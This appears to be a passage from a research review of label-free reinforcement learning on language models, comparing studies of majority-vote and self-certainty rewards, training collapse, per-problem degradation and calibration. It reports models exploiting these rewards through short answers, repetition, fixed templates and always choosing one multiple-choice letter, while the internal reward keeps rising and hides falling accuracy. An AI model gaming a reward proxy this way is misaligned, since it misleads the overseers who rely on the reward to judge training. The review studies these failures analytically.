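Intuitor's gains in mathematics all came within the first ten updates of a 58-update run. Researchers who trained for longer usually saw accuracy peak and then fall, sometimes to zero, while the internal reward kept rising. Their results differ on how soon accuracy falls and whether a small training set prevents the decline.

### Five rewards on 17,000 problems

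In the most systematic test, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a 1.7-billion-parameter model without instruction tuning, on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 math problems. One run used the majority-vote reward and another used the answer key. During training, they had each model write 32 solutions to every problem in AIME 2024, AIME 2025, and AMC 2023 and recorded the average accuracy. They also tracked the vote reward, the token-level entropy, and the reward accuracy, which is how often a rollout's reward matches the one the answer key would give.

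At first, training with the vote matched or beat training with the answer key on all three benchmarks. After that, the vote reward kept rising while reward accuracy and benchmark accuracy fell. Entropy also fell faster with the vote than with the key.

The average vote reward in a group of rollouts is the vote share of the winning answer, so it also measures the model's confidence. When it rises while accuracy falls, the model must be moving towards overconfidence. Someone who watched only the reward would think training was going well.

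He and colleagues checked whether poor settings caused the decline. They tested five internal rewards and tuned the sampling temperature, mini-batch size, KL penalty weight and number of rollouts for each. Training eventually degraded under nearly every combination. They then combined the choices that had most stabilized training and ran it for longer, but accuracy still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, after roughly four passes through the data. They suggest that the pattern may be a fundamental limitation rather than an engineering problem.

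The theory of sharpening explains only part of this, because a model that kept its initial majority answers would still get some problems right. Updates on some problems must also have damaged the model's answers to others, as happened in He and colleagues' run of 1,024 updates on fixed rewards.

### What the model might be learning instead

Shafayat and colleagues had already predicted that this could happen if the model drifted towards giving the same answer to every problem. *Two is better than one* (Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues, 2026) describes the result of Shafayat and colleagues' self-training as complete collapse, with identical outputs whatever the input. Sharpening the answers to each problem separately would not produce this, because different problems start with different majority answers, and a single output has to win the vote on all of them.

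Zhang and colleagues gave another explanation for the decline in their own runs, which began after about 20 updates. They attributed it to the loss of words such as "however" or "suppose", which often mark a turn in an argument. Many continuations are plausible at such points, so the model's entropy there is high, and a reward for certainty discourages these words. The model would then write smoother text that changes direction less often, and so would correct fewer of its mistakes.

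He and colleagues doubt that entropy determines when training fails. In their experiments, base models started with higher entropy than further-trained models, yet collapsed sooner. If high entropy supported reasoning, they argue, the base models should have done better. But they compared different models, while Zhang and colleagues' explanation is about what a single model loses during training. A base model's entropy may come mostly from uncertainty about what kind of text to write, which does little to help reasoning.

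### Three ways to fail

The five rewards in He and colleagues' experiment failed in different ways. With self-certainty and majority voting, accuracy declined slowly and did not collapse within one pass through the data. Rewarding the probability of the whole rollout, as RLSC does, led to very short answers. Rewards based on token-level entropy or average log-probability per token led to repetitive text.

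The short answers and the repetition are the two shortcuts that products and averages over tokens were already expected to favour.

He et al. suggest that normalizing the probability reward by length, for example with a geometric mean or an average log-probability, would probably reduce the bias towards short answers. But the average log-probability is one of the two rewards that ended in repetition, and the geometric mean of the token probabilities ranks rollouts in the same order. Normalizing by length would therefore probably replace the bias towards short answers with repetition.

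Self-certainty is also an average over tokens, so averaging doesn't explain its slower decline. He and colleagues propose that comparing each distribution with the uniform one sharpens it less aggressively than raising probabilities directly. They think majority voting lasts longer because its reward depends only on the final answer, so the model gains nothing from its choice of tokens along the way.

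Self-certainty looks much riskier as a reward in longer training runs. Joarder and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 base models on the same problems as the original Intuitor run and at nearly the same settings, but for 340 steps (between five and six passes) instead of one pass. With self-certainty as the only reward, the model eventually wrote templates of about 100 tokens, with a token-level entropy between 0.03 and 0.17. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GSM8K fell to 0.0% by the end of the extended runs, which lasted 280 or 340 steps. Zhao and colleagues had measured 71.1% after training the same base model for one pass.

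Joarder and colleagues also tried a vote-share reward on its own, and accuracy again ended at 0.0%, but this time answers got longer and entropy rose. In He and colleagues' majority-voting experiment, entropy instead fell, and faster than it did under the answer key. The rewards in the two experiments were not identical, because the vote-share reward gives some credit to minority answers and Joarder and colleagues added a small reward for putting the answer in a box. Still, if accuracy can reach zero while entropy rises, falling entropy can't be a necessary part of the collapse.

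Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, ran Intuitor on three models. All three improved at first, then got worse to varying degrees. For Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, self-certainty rose while accuracy on MATH validation problems fell to zero.

How much harm this does in practice depends on when training stops. Lu and colleagues also took the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy from each Intuitor run and tested it on 12 mathematics and science benchmarks. Average accuracy rose from 39.2% before training to 43.5% for Qwen3-1.7B, and barely changed for Llama, from 24.7% to 24.9%. Using these checkpoints avoided the later collapse, but choosing them required labelled validation problems.

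To find which tokens were responsible, Lu and colleagues sorted the tokens of each response by self-certainty and rewarded only the average of one band. When they rewarded the most certain tenth, accuracy rose quickly and later fell substantially. Rewarding a band from the middle of the ranking produced a high peak in accuracy. With the least certain tenth, the model kept more of its early gain and ended at about 60% validation accuracy. The gains therefore seem to last longer when the reward targets the tokens the model is least sure of. This fits the repetition and templates seen in other runs, because a model can add highly certain tokens without solving anything, but an uncertain step stays in the lowest band however much padding surrounds it.

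### Programming problems

Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, repeated this kind of experiment on programming tasks, which have no short final answer to vote on. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model already trained to imitate a stronger model's long reasoning, on 6,753 competition programming problems, with 16 rollouts of up to 8,192 tokens per problem. They compared four certainty rewards with GRPO using real test cases, and measured accuracy on LiveCodeBench.

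| Reward | Peak accuracy (step) | Final accuracy (step) | Final response length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | 15.2 (50) | 9.3 (200) | Under 650 |
| Token-level entropy | 16.6 (30) | 13.9 (160) | About 8,100 |
| Average log-probability | 15.1 (50) | 13.9 (170) | About 8,000 |
| Gap between top two tokens | 15.0 (40) | 13.3 (150) | About 8,180 |
| Test cases | – | 15.4 (100) | About 5,300 |

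The certainty rewards peak at about the same accuracy as the final score with test cases. The benchmark has only 279 problems, so one percentage point is about three problems, and the differences between the peaks mean little. But the drop in accuracy with self-certainty, from 15.2% to 9.3%, is large enough to matter.

The type of failure does not depend only on the reward. With 16 rollouts, three of the rewards produced responses near the length limit by the end of training. With 12 or 8 rollouts, the same three ended with responses of about 950 to 1,400 tokens. Adding a small KL penalty also led to short responses instead of overlong ones. The results with 16 rollouts are not entirely consistent either. In Jin and colleagues' main comparison, all four rewards had shortened responses from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049 by step 100. Either the responses later grew to the limit,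 or two runs at the same settings failed in opposite ways.

Other measurements changed as the answers got shorter. By step 100, the average entropy along a rollout had fallen from 1.05 to between 0.10 and 0.21 under the certainty rewards, but only to 0.92 with test-case rewards. Self-certainty rose from 23.8 to between 30.6 and 36.2, against 24.5 with test-case rewards. Repetition increased from 0.1% to between 1.7% and 3.0%. Jin and colleagues also counted words associated with reasoning, and the count fell from 12.5 to about 5. Zhang and colleagues' explanation would predict this drop, although much shorter answers would contain fewer such words anyway.

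At step 105, Jin and colleagues compared the confidence of correct and incorrect solutions. Training on self-certainty had raised the scores of both, and the scores overlapped more than in the model trained on test cases. The other three rewards had the same effect. A reward that initially carries some information about correctness therefore loses part of it during training, so later updates rely on a weaker signal.

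Jin and colleagues also tested whether the damage was permanent by switching to test cases partway through and training for 40 more steps. A model switched after 50 steps of self-certainty training reached 15.1%, close to the 15.4% from using test cases throughout. Models switched after 80 and 105 steps reached only 12.5% and 12.0%. They conclude that training on test cases cannot recover the performance of later checkpoints. That holds for self-certainty, but a model trained on token-level entropy recovered to 14.8% when switched after 105 steps, compared with 15.1% when switched after 50. The first 50 steps of label-free training did not improve on using test cases throughout.

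### What determines the timing

Published collapse times range from fewer than 20 steps to about 1,000, but steps are a poor unit of comparison because the amount of training in each one varies widely. The mini-batch size sets how many problems go into each weight update, so a step with 32 problems makes 32 updates if the mini-batch size is one and a single update if it is 32. He and colleagues found that a mini-batch of one brought the collapse forward, partly because it makes more updates per step. Jin and colleagues saw something similar when they used each batch three times instead of once. Self-certainty then peaked at step 20 and fell to 9.2% by step 103.

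More rollouts per problem also tend to make collapse happen earlier. He and colleagues saw this when they increased the number to 32. In the programming experiments, self-certainty rose fastest with 16 rollouts, the largest number tested. Final accuracy was also higher with fewer rollouts, at 14.6% with 8 and 14.2% with 12, but those runs lasted only 80 and 70 steps, so they can't be compared directly with the 200-step run that ended at 9.3%.

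Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct on 83 AMC problems with 16, 32 or 64 rollouts, and found that more rollouts gave steadier pseudo-labels and steadier improvement. The benefit may depend on how often the model's most common answers are right. A vote among more rollouts picks those answers more reliably, which should speed up learning where they are mostly right and speed up the damage once they are mostly wrong. The model began with a single-sample accuracy of 46.8%, so its majority answers were probably right on a good share of the problems.

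Sampling temperature made less difference. In the programming experiments, a temperature of 1.2 gave slightly higher peak accuracy than 0.8 for two of the four rewards, but lower final accuracy for all four. Jin and colleagues nevertheless recommend high temperature, along with a moderate number of rollouts and an early switch to verifiable rewards. Their advice about temperature makes sense only if training stops near the peak.

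The starting model seems to matter most. He and colleagues trained two pairs of models on DAPO-17k with majority voting:

| Model | Earlier training | What happened to reward accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Pretraining only | Near zero by step 200 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Imitation of long reasoning | Above 80% throughout |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Pretraining only | Failed by step 40 |
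| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT | Instruction tuning | Collapsed later, after accuracy had first risen |

In both families, the model that had already been trained beyond the base model lasted longer before its accuracy fell. This fits the finding that much of the early gain in base models comes from learning to give well-formed answers. When a base model writes badly formed answers, the vote has few usable answers to count, and the most common one may be an accident of formatting. He et al. also conclude that Qwen models are fundamentally more stable than Llama models. Two pairs of models are weak evidence for that, especially since the distilled Qwen model had practised long mathematical reasoning and the Llama model had received more general instruction tuning.

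Jin and colleagues trained the same distilled Qwen model. It stayed stable on mathematics with majority voting, but on programming problems with certainty rewards, its answers shrank to around a thousand tokens or fewer within 100 steps. So a model can be a good starting point for one kind of label-free training but not for another. The two experiments differed in both task and reward, so comparing them can't separate the effects of each.

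Model size does not clearly protect against collapse. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct has more than four times as many parameters as the distilled model, but it followed nearly the same course under all four certainty rewards. Qwen3-4B did better with self-certainty and token-level entropy, which kept its responses longer than the other two rewards did. These experiments used models of at most eight billion parameters, so they don't show how quickly the much larger models now in use would collapse.

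### Using the collapse as a measurement

If the starting model determines when training collapses, the time of collapse should provide information about the model. A paper by He and colleagues defines the Model Collapse Step as the step at which reward accuracy falls below 1% during training with majority voting. They propose it as an efficient way to predict how much a model would gain from training with an answer key, which is useful when choosing among base models.

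Across seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families, those that took longer to collapse gained more on AIME 2024 after one training pass through DAPO-17k with the answer key. The Model Collapse Step predicted these gains better than the usual shortcut, which compares the chance of at least one correct answer in 256 attempts with the chance in a single attempt. That shortcut is also useless for multiple-choice questions, because 256 guesses will almost certainly include the right option.

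For speed, He and colleagues used a mini-batch of one and eight rollouts per problem. The seven models collapsed after 22, 14, 19, 112, 128, 172 and 195 steps. Finding these step counts took 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for training all seven models with the answer key. Changing the mini-batch size or the number of rollouts changed when the models collapsed but left their ranking mostly the same.

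The seven values fall into two groups, one between 14 and 22 steps and one between 112 and 195. A strong correlation with the gain could come entirely from the difference between the groups, in which case the measure would separate good candidates from bad ones but not rank the good ones. Seven models are too few to tell whether this is the case.

The 1% threshold is also more extreme than it looks. A step with 32 problems and eight rollouts each has 256 rewards, so a reward accuracy below 1% means that at most two of them match those the answer key would give. If seven rollouts in a group agree on a wrong answer and the eighth gives a different wrong answer, the eighth correctly gets a reward of 0, and the group's reward accuracy is 12.5%. Accuracy therefore falls below 1% only when nearly every group agrees unanimously on a wrong answer. He and colleagues describe the Model Collapse Step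 as the point where amplification turns from beneficial to harmful, but that point must come well before nearly all the model's answers are wrong, so the measure records the end of the collapse.

He and colleagues also say that reward accuracy requires no labels, but it does, because it compares each reward with the answer key. Only the training itself is label-free. A small labelled sample would probably be enough to measure reward accuracy. Without one, the only visible sign would be that the rollouts agree with each other, which also happens when a model has learned the right answers.

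### Are small training sets safe?

TTRL often trains on only 30 problems and goes over them many times, and its published results don't show a collapse. He and colleagues therefore tested whether the size of the training set matters. They took random subsets of DAPO-17k and trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with majority voting for exactly 600 steps of 32 problems each, so a smaller subset meant more visits to each problem:

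| Problems in the training set | Visits to each problem | Result after 600 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 600 | Stable |
| 128 | 150 | Stable |
| 512 | About 38 | Collapse |
| 2,048 | About 9 | Collapse |
| 8,192 | About 2 | Collapse |
| 16,384 | About 1 | Collapse |

The experiment was repeated with three random seeds for each of the three smallest training-set sizes. None of the runs with 32 problems collapsed, but all of those with 512 did. With 32 problems, the rollouts soon gave the same answer to nearly every problem, while accuracy on those problems stayed high.

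They explain this as local overfitting, in which the model memorizes its answers to a few problems and otherwise hardly changes. As evidence, they measured each model's KL divergence from its starting point. After 600 steps, it was 0.057 for the model trained on 32 problems and about twice that for the model trained on 512.

Small training sets may be safe with majority voting because training effectively ends early. GRPO makes no update on a problem once all its rollouts agree, since they all get the same reward. With 32 problems, the model soon reaches agreement on all of them and training then changes almost nothing, whereas with thousands of problems some rollouts always disagree, so the updates continue. If this explanation is right, a small set would not protect a model trained on self-certainty or entropy, because those scores almost never tie.

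He and colleagues then deliberately chose a bad training set. They sampled 64 answers to each problem in DAPO-17k and picked 32 problems on which the most common answer was wrong and made up more than 40% of the samples. At first, the vote among eight rollouts still produced one or two correct pseudo-labels per step, but after 100 steps it produced none. The model converged on wrong answers to the training problems, yet its accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 improved.

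The results with random rewards make this less surprising. Qwen3-1.7B-Base had no instruction tuning, so even training on wrong answers can make it more likely to finish its solutions and state a final answer. The result supports the claim that training on a few wrong majority answers does little harm elsewhere, but it is only weak evidence that such training improves reasoning.

Wang and colleagues appear to contradict the claim that small training sets are safe. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the 30 problems of AIME 2025 and saw what they call a self-reinforcing collapse. The share of the most common answer rose towards 100% while accuracy fell to zero. Nearly all of the pseudo-labels were wrong throughout training.

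The results conflict mostly because the two teams measured accuracy on different problems. Wang and colleagues tested their model on the problems it was training on, while He and colleagues tested theirs on other problems. On the training problems, both experiments found near-complete agreement on wrong answers within each model's responses, as expected from sharpening when the initial majority answers are wrong.

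The fall to zero in Wang and colleagues' experiment was also very small. Before training, the model's accuracy on AIME 2025 was 0.8%, or about eight correct answers out of 960 (32 answers to each of the 30 problems). The important change was in the model's confidence. Its wrong answers were scattered before training and became nearly unanimous.

The two experiments also differed in the starting model. An instruction-tuned model can already present an answer properly, so it has less to gain from bad training than Qwen3-1.7B-Base had. The number of passes over the problems can't explain the difference in results, since Wang and colleagues made 240 and He and colleagues made 600. Testing the model from the AIME 2025 run on other problems, such as those in MATH-500, would show whether the run damaged it more generally.

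Wang and colleagues also ran TTRL on five models and several benchmarks of different sizes, and they always reported the last checkpoint instead of the best one. Accuracy before and after training was as follows, in percent:

| Model | AIME 2025 (30 problems) | AMC (83) | MATH-500 (500) | MMLU-Pro mathematics (1,351) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 0.8 → collapse | 22.0 → 33.6 | 50.7 → 62.3 | 39.5 → 10.9 |
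| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 2.4 → 3.3 | 34.3 → 44.8 | 63.5 → 70.9 | 53.6 → 46.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 6.1 → 17.4 | 43.1 → 52.7 | 74.0 → 79.5 | 72.4 → 76.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 8.0 → 15.2 | 46.8 → 53.7 | 73.2 → 77.9 | 55.2 → 65.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.3 → collapse | 18.5 → 29.9 | 40.3 → 57.4 | 43.5 → collapse |

On AIME 2025, only the two models that started below 1% collapsed. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's score of 3.3% is one problem out of 30, which is what a model would score if it always gave its majority answer and that answer was correct on one problem. If that happened, it went through the same process as the smaller Qwen model, which had no correct majority answers.

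The MATH-500 results are evidence against a fixed limit on the size of the training set. With 500 problems, 32 per step and 40 passes, Wang and colleagues' runs lasted about 600 steps, practically the same as He and colleagues' 512-problem runs. All five of Wang and colleagues' models improved, whereas Qwen3-1.7B-Base collapsed in every 512-problem run. The five models were instruction-tuned and answered between 40% and 74% of problems correctly before training. The boundary between 128 and 512 problems probably applies only to Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the dataset He and colleagues used.

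On the MMLU-Pro questions, the three models that started below 54% accuracy got worse, and the two that started above 55% improved. These runs were also the longest, at about 3,400 steps. MMLU-Pro is multiple-choice, with up to ten options per question, so the smallest Qwen model's final 10.9% is about what a model would score by choosing the same letter every time. That shortcut is easy to find because multiple-choice questions all use the same few letters as answers.

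Certainty rewards did much worse on small sets. Wang and colleagues trained the same five models with RENT's entropy reward. On the three smallest benchmarks, with 30, 30 and 83 problems, RENT collapsed in seven of 15 runs and TTRL in two. Low initial accuracy does not explain all of these failures, because Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct collapsed on AMC after starting at 34.3%. RENT also collapsed when it trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on MATH-500, where Prabhudesai and colleagues had reported a gain. The two studies used different settings and training lengths, and a shorter run could end before a late collapse.

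Jin and colleagues found the same pattern for certainty rewards in programming experiments. When they trained models on the same 279 LiveCodeBench problems they used for testing, accuracy declined more slowly than with the large training set. Responses began to shrink sharply at around step 70. The self-certainty reward still lowered accuracy from 16% to 10%, while accuracy with the token-level entropy reward held at about 14%. Rewarding the gap between the top two tokens led to severe repetition. A decline is expected even with fewer problems, because these rewards keep producing updates after the rollouts agree.

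## Tracking single problems: which answers become confidently wrong

Most of the evidence on long runs consists of average accuracies, which can rise while accuracy on some problems falls sharply. Suppose that before training, a model solves 60 of a benchmark's 100 problems on 70% of attempts, another 20 on 60% of attempts, and the last 20 never, for an average accuracy of 54%. After training, it solves the first 60 every time and always gives the same wrong answer to each of the other 40, so average accuracy rises to 60%. But a user who sampled many answers and took the most common one would have been right on 80 problems before training and is now right on 60. Vote share is now 1 on every problem, so the user can no longer use it to spot the 40 wrong answers.

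Sharpening alone cannot explain the 20 problems that the model lost. The right answer had a majority on each, so training on that problem alone should have strengthened that answer. Researchers have to follow each problem separately to find out how often such losses happen.

### Six outcomes for a problem

Lin, Kuai and colleagues did this for majority-vote training in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. They ran TTRL on three models and recorded the fraction of correct responses to each problem. A problem's starting accuracy is the average over the first three checkpoints, and its final accuracy is the average over the last five. These two numbers determine its class:

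| Class | Starting accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Always Right | At least 0.7 | At least 0.6 |
| Degraded | At least 0.5 | More than 0.2 below the start |
| Learned | Below 0.15 | At least 0.5 |
| Marginal Degraded | 0.15 to 0.7 | More than 0.15 below the start |
| Marginal Stable | 0.15 to 0.7 | At most 0.15 below the start, or higher |
| Always Wrong | Below 0.15 | Below 0.5 |

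Over the three models and two benchmarks, AIME 2025 and MATH-500, 44.5% of problems were Stable Always Right, 0.7% were Learned and 21.6% were Degraded. Lin and colleagues conclude that TTRL mostly sharpens answers the model could already give, and that it corrupts about 31 problems for each one it teaches. The results vary enormously between models and benchmarks (in percent of problems):

| Model | Benchmark | Stable Always Right | Learned | Degraded | Always Wrong |
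|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | MATH-500 | 2.8 | 0.2 | 53.8 | 36.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | AMC | 24.1 | 1.2 | 12.0 | 55.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | AIME 2024 | 13.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 76.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | MATH-500 | 63.0 | 0.6 | 13.8 | 20.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | AMC | 48.2 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 47.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | AIME 2025 | 13.3 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 76.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | MATH-500 | 74.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | – |

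On MATH-500, the Llama model lost 269 problems and Qwen3-4B lost four. Lin and colleagues find that the damage is worst when a benchmark is moderately hard for the model. They argue that the model can then produce plausible wrong answers that attract a majority, but cannot recover from them. Part of this pattern follows from the definitions, because a problem can only be Degraded if the model got it right at least half the time at the start. The model therefore has few problems to lose on a benchmark it can hardly solve.

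The Always Wrong class matters at least as much for calibration. A problem stays in this class even if the model's wrong answers go from scattered to unanimous, as they did when Wang and colleagues trained a model on AIME 2025. The classes therefore don't show that the model has become confidently wrong.

### Where the 31-to-1 ratio comes from

The thresholds treat gains and losses differently. A fall from 0.75 to 0.5 counts as Degraded, although the right answer may still win the vote. A rise from 0.3 to 0.9 counts as Marginal Stable rather than Learned, because the problem started above 0.15. The classes also overlap and leave gaps. A problem that falls from 0.9 to 0.65 meets the conditions for both Stable Always Right and Degraded, while one that falls from 0.75 to 0.58 fits no class.

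These thresholds matter little for the Llama model, which has the most losses. Subtracting the other five classes leaves at most two of its MATH-500 problems (0.4%) in Marginal Stable. Counting both as Learned would raise that class from one problem to three, compared with 269 in Degraded.

The way the study measures starting accuracy matters more. It uses the first three checkpoints, which come after training has begun, and much of the gain from label-free training comes early. Qwen3-4B answered only 52.9% of MATH-500 attempts correctly before training. If 74.4% of the problems had already had an accuracy of 0.7 or more, those problems alone would have contributed at least 52.1 points, leaving at most 0.8 points for all the others. Many of the 74.4% probably improved before the third checkpoint, so the study counted them as already solved. Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose to 89.1%, yet only two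 problems count as Learned. Some of this gain may just be better-formed answers, but the 44.5% still overstates how many problems the models could solve before training.

The ratio of Degraded to Learned cases also depends on pooling the models. Three models and 530 problems make 1,590 cases, and about 343 of them (21.6%) are Degraded. The Llama model's run on MATH-500 accounts for 269 of those, or 78%. Without that run, there are about 74 Degraded cases and 10 Learned ones, a ratio of about 7 to 1.

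That run is also hard to reconcile with the model's reported accuracy. Lin and colleagues report that accuracy fell by an average of 63 percentage points on its Degraded problems. These make up 53.8% of the benchmark, so they should lower overall accuracy by 34 points. The other classes had almost no gains to offset this, and all six together imply a fall of about 36 points. But the paper reports that single-sample accuracy rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the same calculation implies a fall of about 9 points, but reported accuracy rose from 77.2% to 81.0%.

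Lin and colleagues say that the average conceals the damage because sharpening on solved problems outweighs it. That cannot be true of the Llama model, because only 2.8% of its problems stayed solved. The reported accuracy may come from an earlier checkpoint than the outcome classes. The run was long (30 passes, about 1,900 steps) and used a mini-batch size of one, which made collapse happen earlier in experiments by He and colleagues. If the model collapsed late in the run, both numbers could be right, but then the damage would also have been visible in the average accuracy at the end of training.

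Wang and colleagues saw less damage in a smaller test. They followed Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct on the 83 AMC problems, using the problems that its initial majority vote solved as a reference set. During training, the model learned to solve most of this set and occasionally solved problems outside it. It failed to recover some problems in the set, and its performance on some problems got worse. Losses on individual problems therefore seem real, but the 31-to-1 ratio is a poor estimate of how common they are.

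### How the right answer loses the vote

To see when losses happen, Lin and colleagues compute what they call the flip rate, which requires no labels. For a whole batch, it is the fraction of problems whose majority answer changed since the previous step. For a single problem, it is the fraction of recent steps, five by default, at which the majority answer changed. If six successive votes on a problem give 12, 15, 12, 15, 15 and 15, the answer changed at three of the five steps, so the flip rate is 0.6.

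The flip rate typically rises early in training, while the rollouts are split among several answers, and then falls as they settle on one. In the Llama model's run on AMC, the right answer still won the vote on more than 31% of problems while the flip rate was rising. The flip rate then dropped sharply, the votes settled on wrong answers, and accuracy fell afterwards. On MATH-500, the right answer appeared in 41.1% of the Llama model's samples while the flip rate was high, but in only 3.3% after it fell. At that rate, about two of 64 rollouts are correct, and both get a reward of 0. Lin and colleagues call the early period, when the right answer can still win the vote, the Correct-Answer Extinction Window.

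They also tracked how often the right answer won the vote on problems that ended up Degraded or Always Wrong. For the Llama model on MATH-500, it won about 58% of these votes at the start and almost none in the last third of training. Some of this decline is guaranteed, because they chose problems that ended badly. Degraded problems make up 60% of the group and had to start with at least half of their responses correct, so a starting value near 58% is expected. The timing is more informative, since it shows that most of the loss happens early.

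However, the flip rate falls whenever a model settles on an answer, right or wrong. It can also be low from the start on a problem where the majority answer is stable but wrong. A developer might therefore use a falling flip rate to decide when to check a run, but would still need some labels to know whether the settled answers are right.

Lin and colleagues explain the losses this way: each time a wrong answer wins the vote, the right answer becomes less likely to win the next one. This is plausible when the two answers start with nearly equal shares of the rollouts. But the Llama model's Degraded problems lost 0.63 in accuracy on average, so their average starting accuracy was at least 0.63. If each rollout gives the right answer with probability 0.63 and otherwise gives the same wrong answer, a vote among 64 rollouts picks the wrong answer only about 2% of the time.

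Updates on other problems are a more likely cause, since they change the same weights. Lin and colleagues similarly say that training on hard problems erodes performance on easier ones. Wang and colleagues added a safeguard to their method for problems where all rollouts once agreed but a later vote chose a different answer. Sharpening on a single problem would almost never cause such a reversal.

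### Training on one problem at a time

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 random MATH-500 problems to remove the influence of other problems. Each problem got 100 passes, with eight rollouts per pass. The reward was the average log-probability of a rollout's tokens, which they call trajectory-level entropy, so this experiment tests a certainty reward, not majority voting.

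They recorded whether the model's greedy answer was right, meaning the answer it gives when it always chooses the most likely next token. Because this involves no sampling, the answer stays the same if the model only becomes more confident in it, and changes only if a different token becomes the most likely at some step.

The greedy answer changed between right and wrong on only three of the 25 problems, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong. The model's confidence rose on all 25, including the problems it kept getting wrong. With so few problems, the true rate of change between right and wrong could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

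The direction of change depended on whether the most confident of the eight rollouts, which received the highest reward, was right. On the two problems that improved, the greedy answer was wrong at first, but the most confident rollout was usually right, and training moved the model towards it. On the problem that got worse, the most confident rollout alternated between right and wrong. On two of the problems that stayed wrong, it was wrong for almost all of training. A certainty reward can therefore correct a greedy answer, but only if the model is already most confident in a correct rollout.

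Only one problem in 25 went from right to wrong, which is consistent with the idea that most losses in ordinary training come from updates on other problems. The comparison is loose because Lin and colleagues used different models and a different reward.

Training on one problem can also improve answers to others. In a second experiment, He and colleagues chose six problems on which the most confident rollout was mostly wrong and again trained on each one separately. The greedy answers to two problems outside the six went from wrong to right. But both had also improved when the model trained on them directly, so they may have been unusually easy to correct. He and colleagues did not report a matching test on problems that the model initially got right, which would have shown whether training on wrong answers also makes correct answers to other problems wrong.

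### False majorities are more common on harder problems

How many answers become confidently wrong under voting depends mainly on how often the majority is wrong to begin with. Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, measured the share of false majorities on several benchmarks and report that it rises sharply with difficulty. Their results for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which they trained with TTRL on MATH-500, give an idea of the scale:

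| Difficulty level | Accuracy before training (%) | Accuracy after training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 25.9 | 95.0 |
| 2 | 33.0 | 88.0 |
| 3 | 36.3 | 85.0 |
| 4 | 32.5 | 69.7 |
| 5 (hardest) | 22.3 | 47.0 |

If voting has made the rollouts nearly unanimous, most remaining errors come from problems on which the model has settled on a wrong answer. Those would be about 5% of problems at the easiest level and 53% at the hardest. These estimates are rough because the model may not have settled on an answer to some problems, and the final majority can differ from the initial one.

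As in Zuo and colleagues' test by difficulty level, accuracy before training hardly varies with difficulty, so it poorly predicts where a wrong answer will win the vote. On the easiest problems, wrong answers were probably scattered or unfinished, so the right answer could win with a small share of the votes. The hardest problems had more cases where a wrong answer won or the right one was missing altogether.

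Liao and colleagues also recounted the votes after a program had checked each rollout, giving extra weight to those that passed. The recount changed the pseudo-label on 12.87% of MATH-500 problems and 10.75% of AMC problems, but only 5.40% of AIME 2024 problems, where false majorities should be most common. The share was probably lowest there because the right answer to a hard problem often appears in too few rollouts to win even with extra weight. The checks were only about 73% accurate for this model, so some changes may have replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

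### Larger models and other subjects

The largest model in any of these per-problem studies has seven billion parameters, and most of the problems come from mathematics competitions. Size alone does not predict how many problems a model loses in this range, since Qwen3-4B lost far fewer on MATH-500 than the larger Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A much larger model would probably have few false majorities on MATH-500. But developers would have little reason to train it on such easy problems without labels, and on problems that are hard for it, false majorities could be as common as they are for small models on AIME.

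There is little evidence from outside mathematics. Liao and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on logic puzzles about two characters, each of whom either always lies or always tells the truth. TTRL lowered its accuracy on held-out puzzles from 52.1% to 48.6% (standard deviation 1.3 points for each). Each puzzle has only four possible answers, so wrong rollouts are much more likely to agree than on a problem whose answer could be any number. Voting may therefore be riskier on tasks with few possible answers, but results from one small model on one kind of puzzle are not enough to establish that.

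Some of the researchers also have a stake in the results. Lin et al. and Liao et al. each present a remedy for false majorities, which looks more useful if plain voting fails badly. He et al. do not propose a remedy, but several of them, including Zuo, also developed TTRL, which they argue is safe on small sets of problems. An independent rerun of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH-500 would be especially useful, with accuracy and the outcome classes measured at the same checkpoint.

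## Direct measurements of calibration

The papers introducing Intuitor, RENT, EM-RL and TTRL evaluate them mainly by accuracy. Prabhudesai and colleagues report that accuracy improved as RENT raised the model's confidence. This doesn't show whether calibration improved, because the gap between confidence and accuracy can grow while both rise. For example, if accuracy goes from 76% to 82% and average confidence from 85% to 97%, the gap widens from 9 points to 15. Few studies measure calibration before and after label-free training, and most of the useful numbers come from training with correct answers.

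### Models trained without labels

In *TTCL*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) introduce test-time calibration learning, which trains a model to state better-calibrated confidence without labels. They argue that earlier label-free methods reward agreement or certainty but have no objective for calibration, so the trained models may still express confidence that doesn't reflect their uncertainty. Their experiments with majority voting come close to testing this directly.

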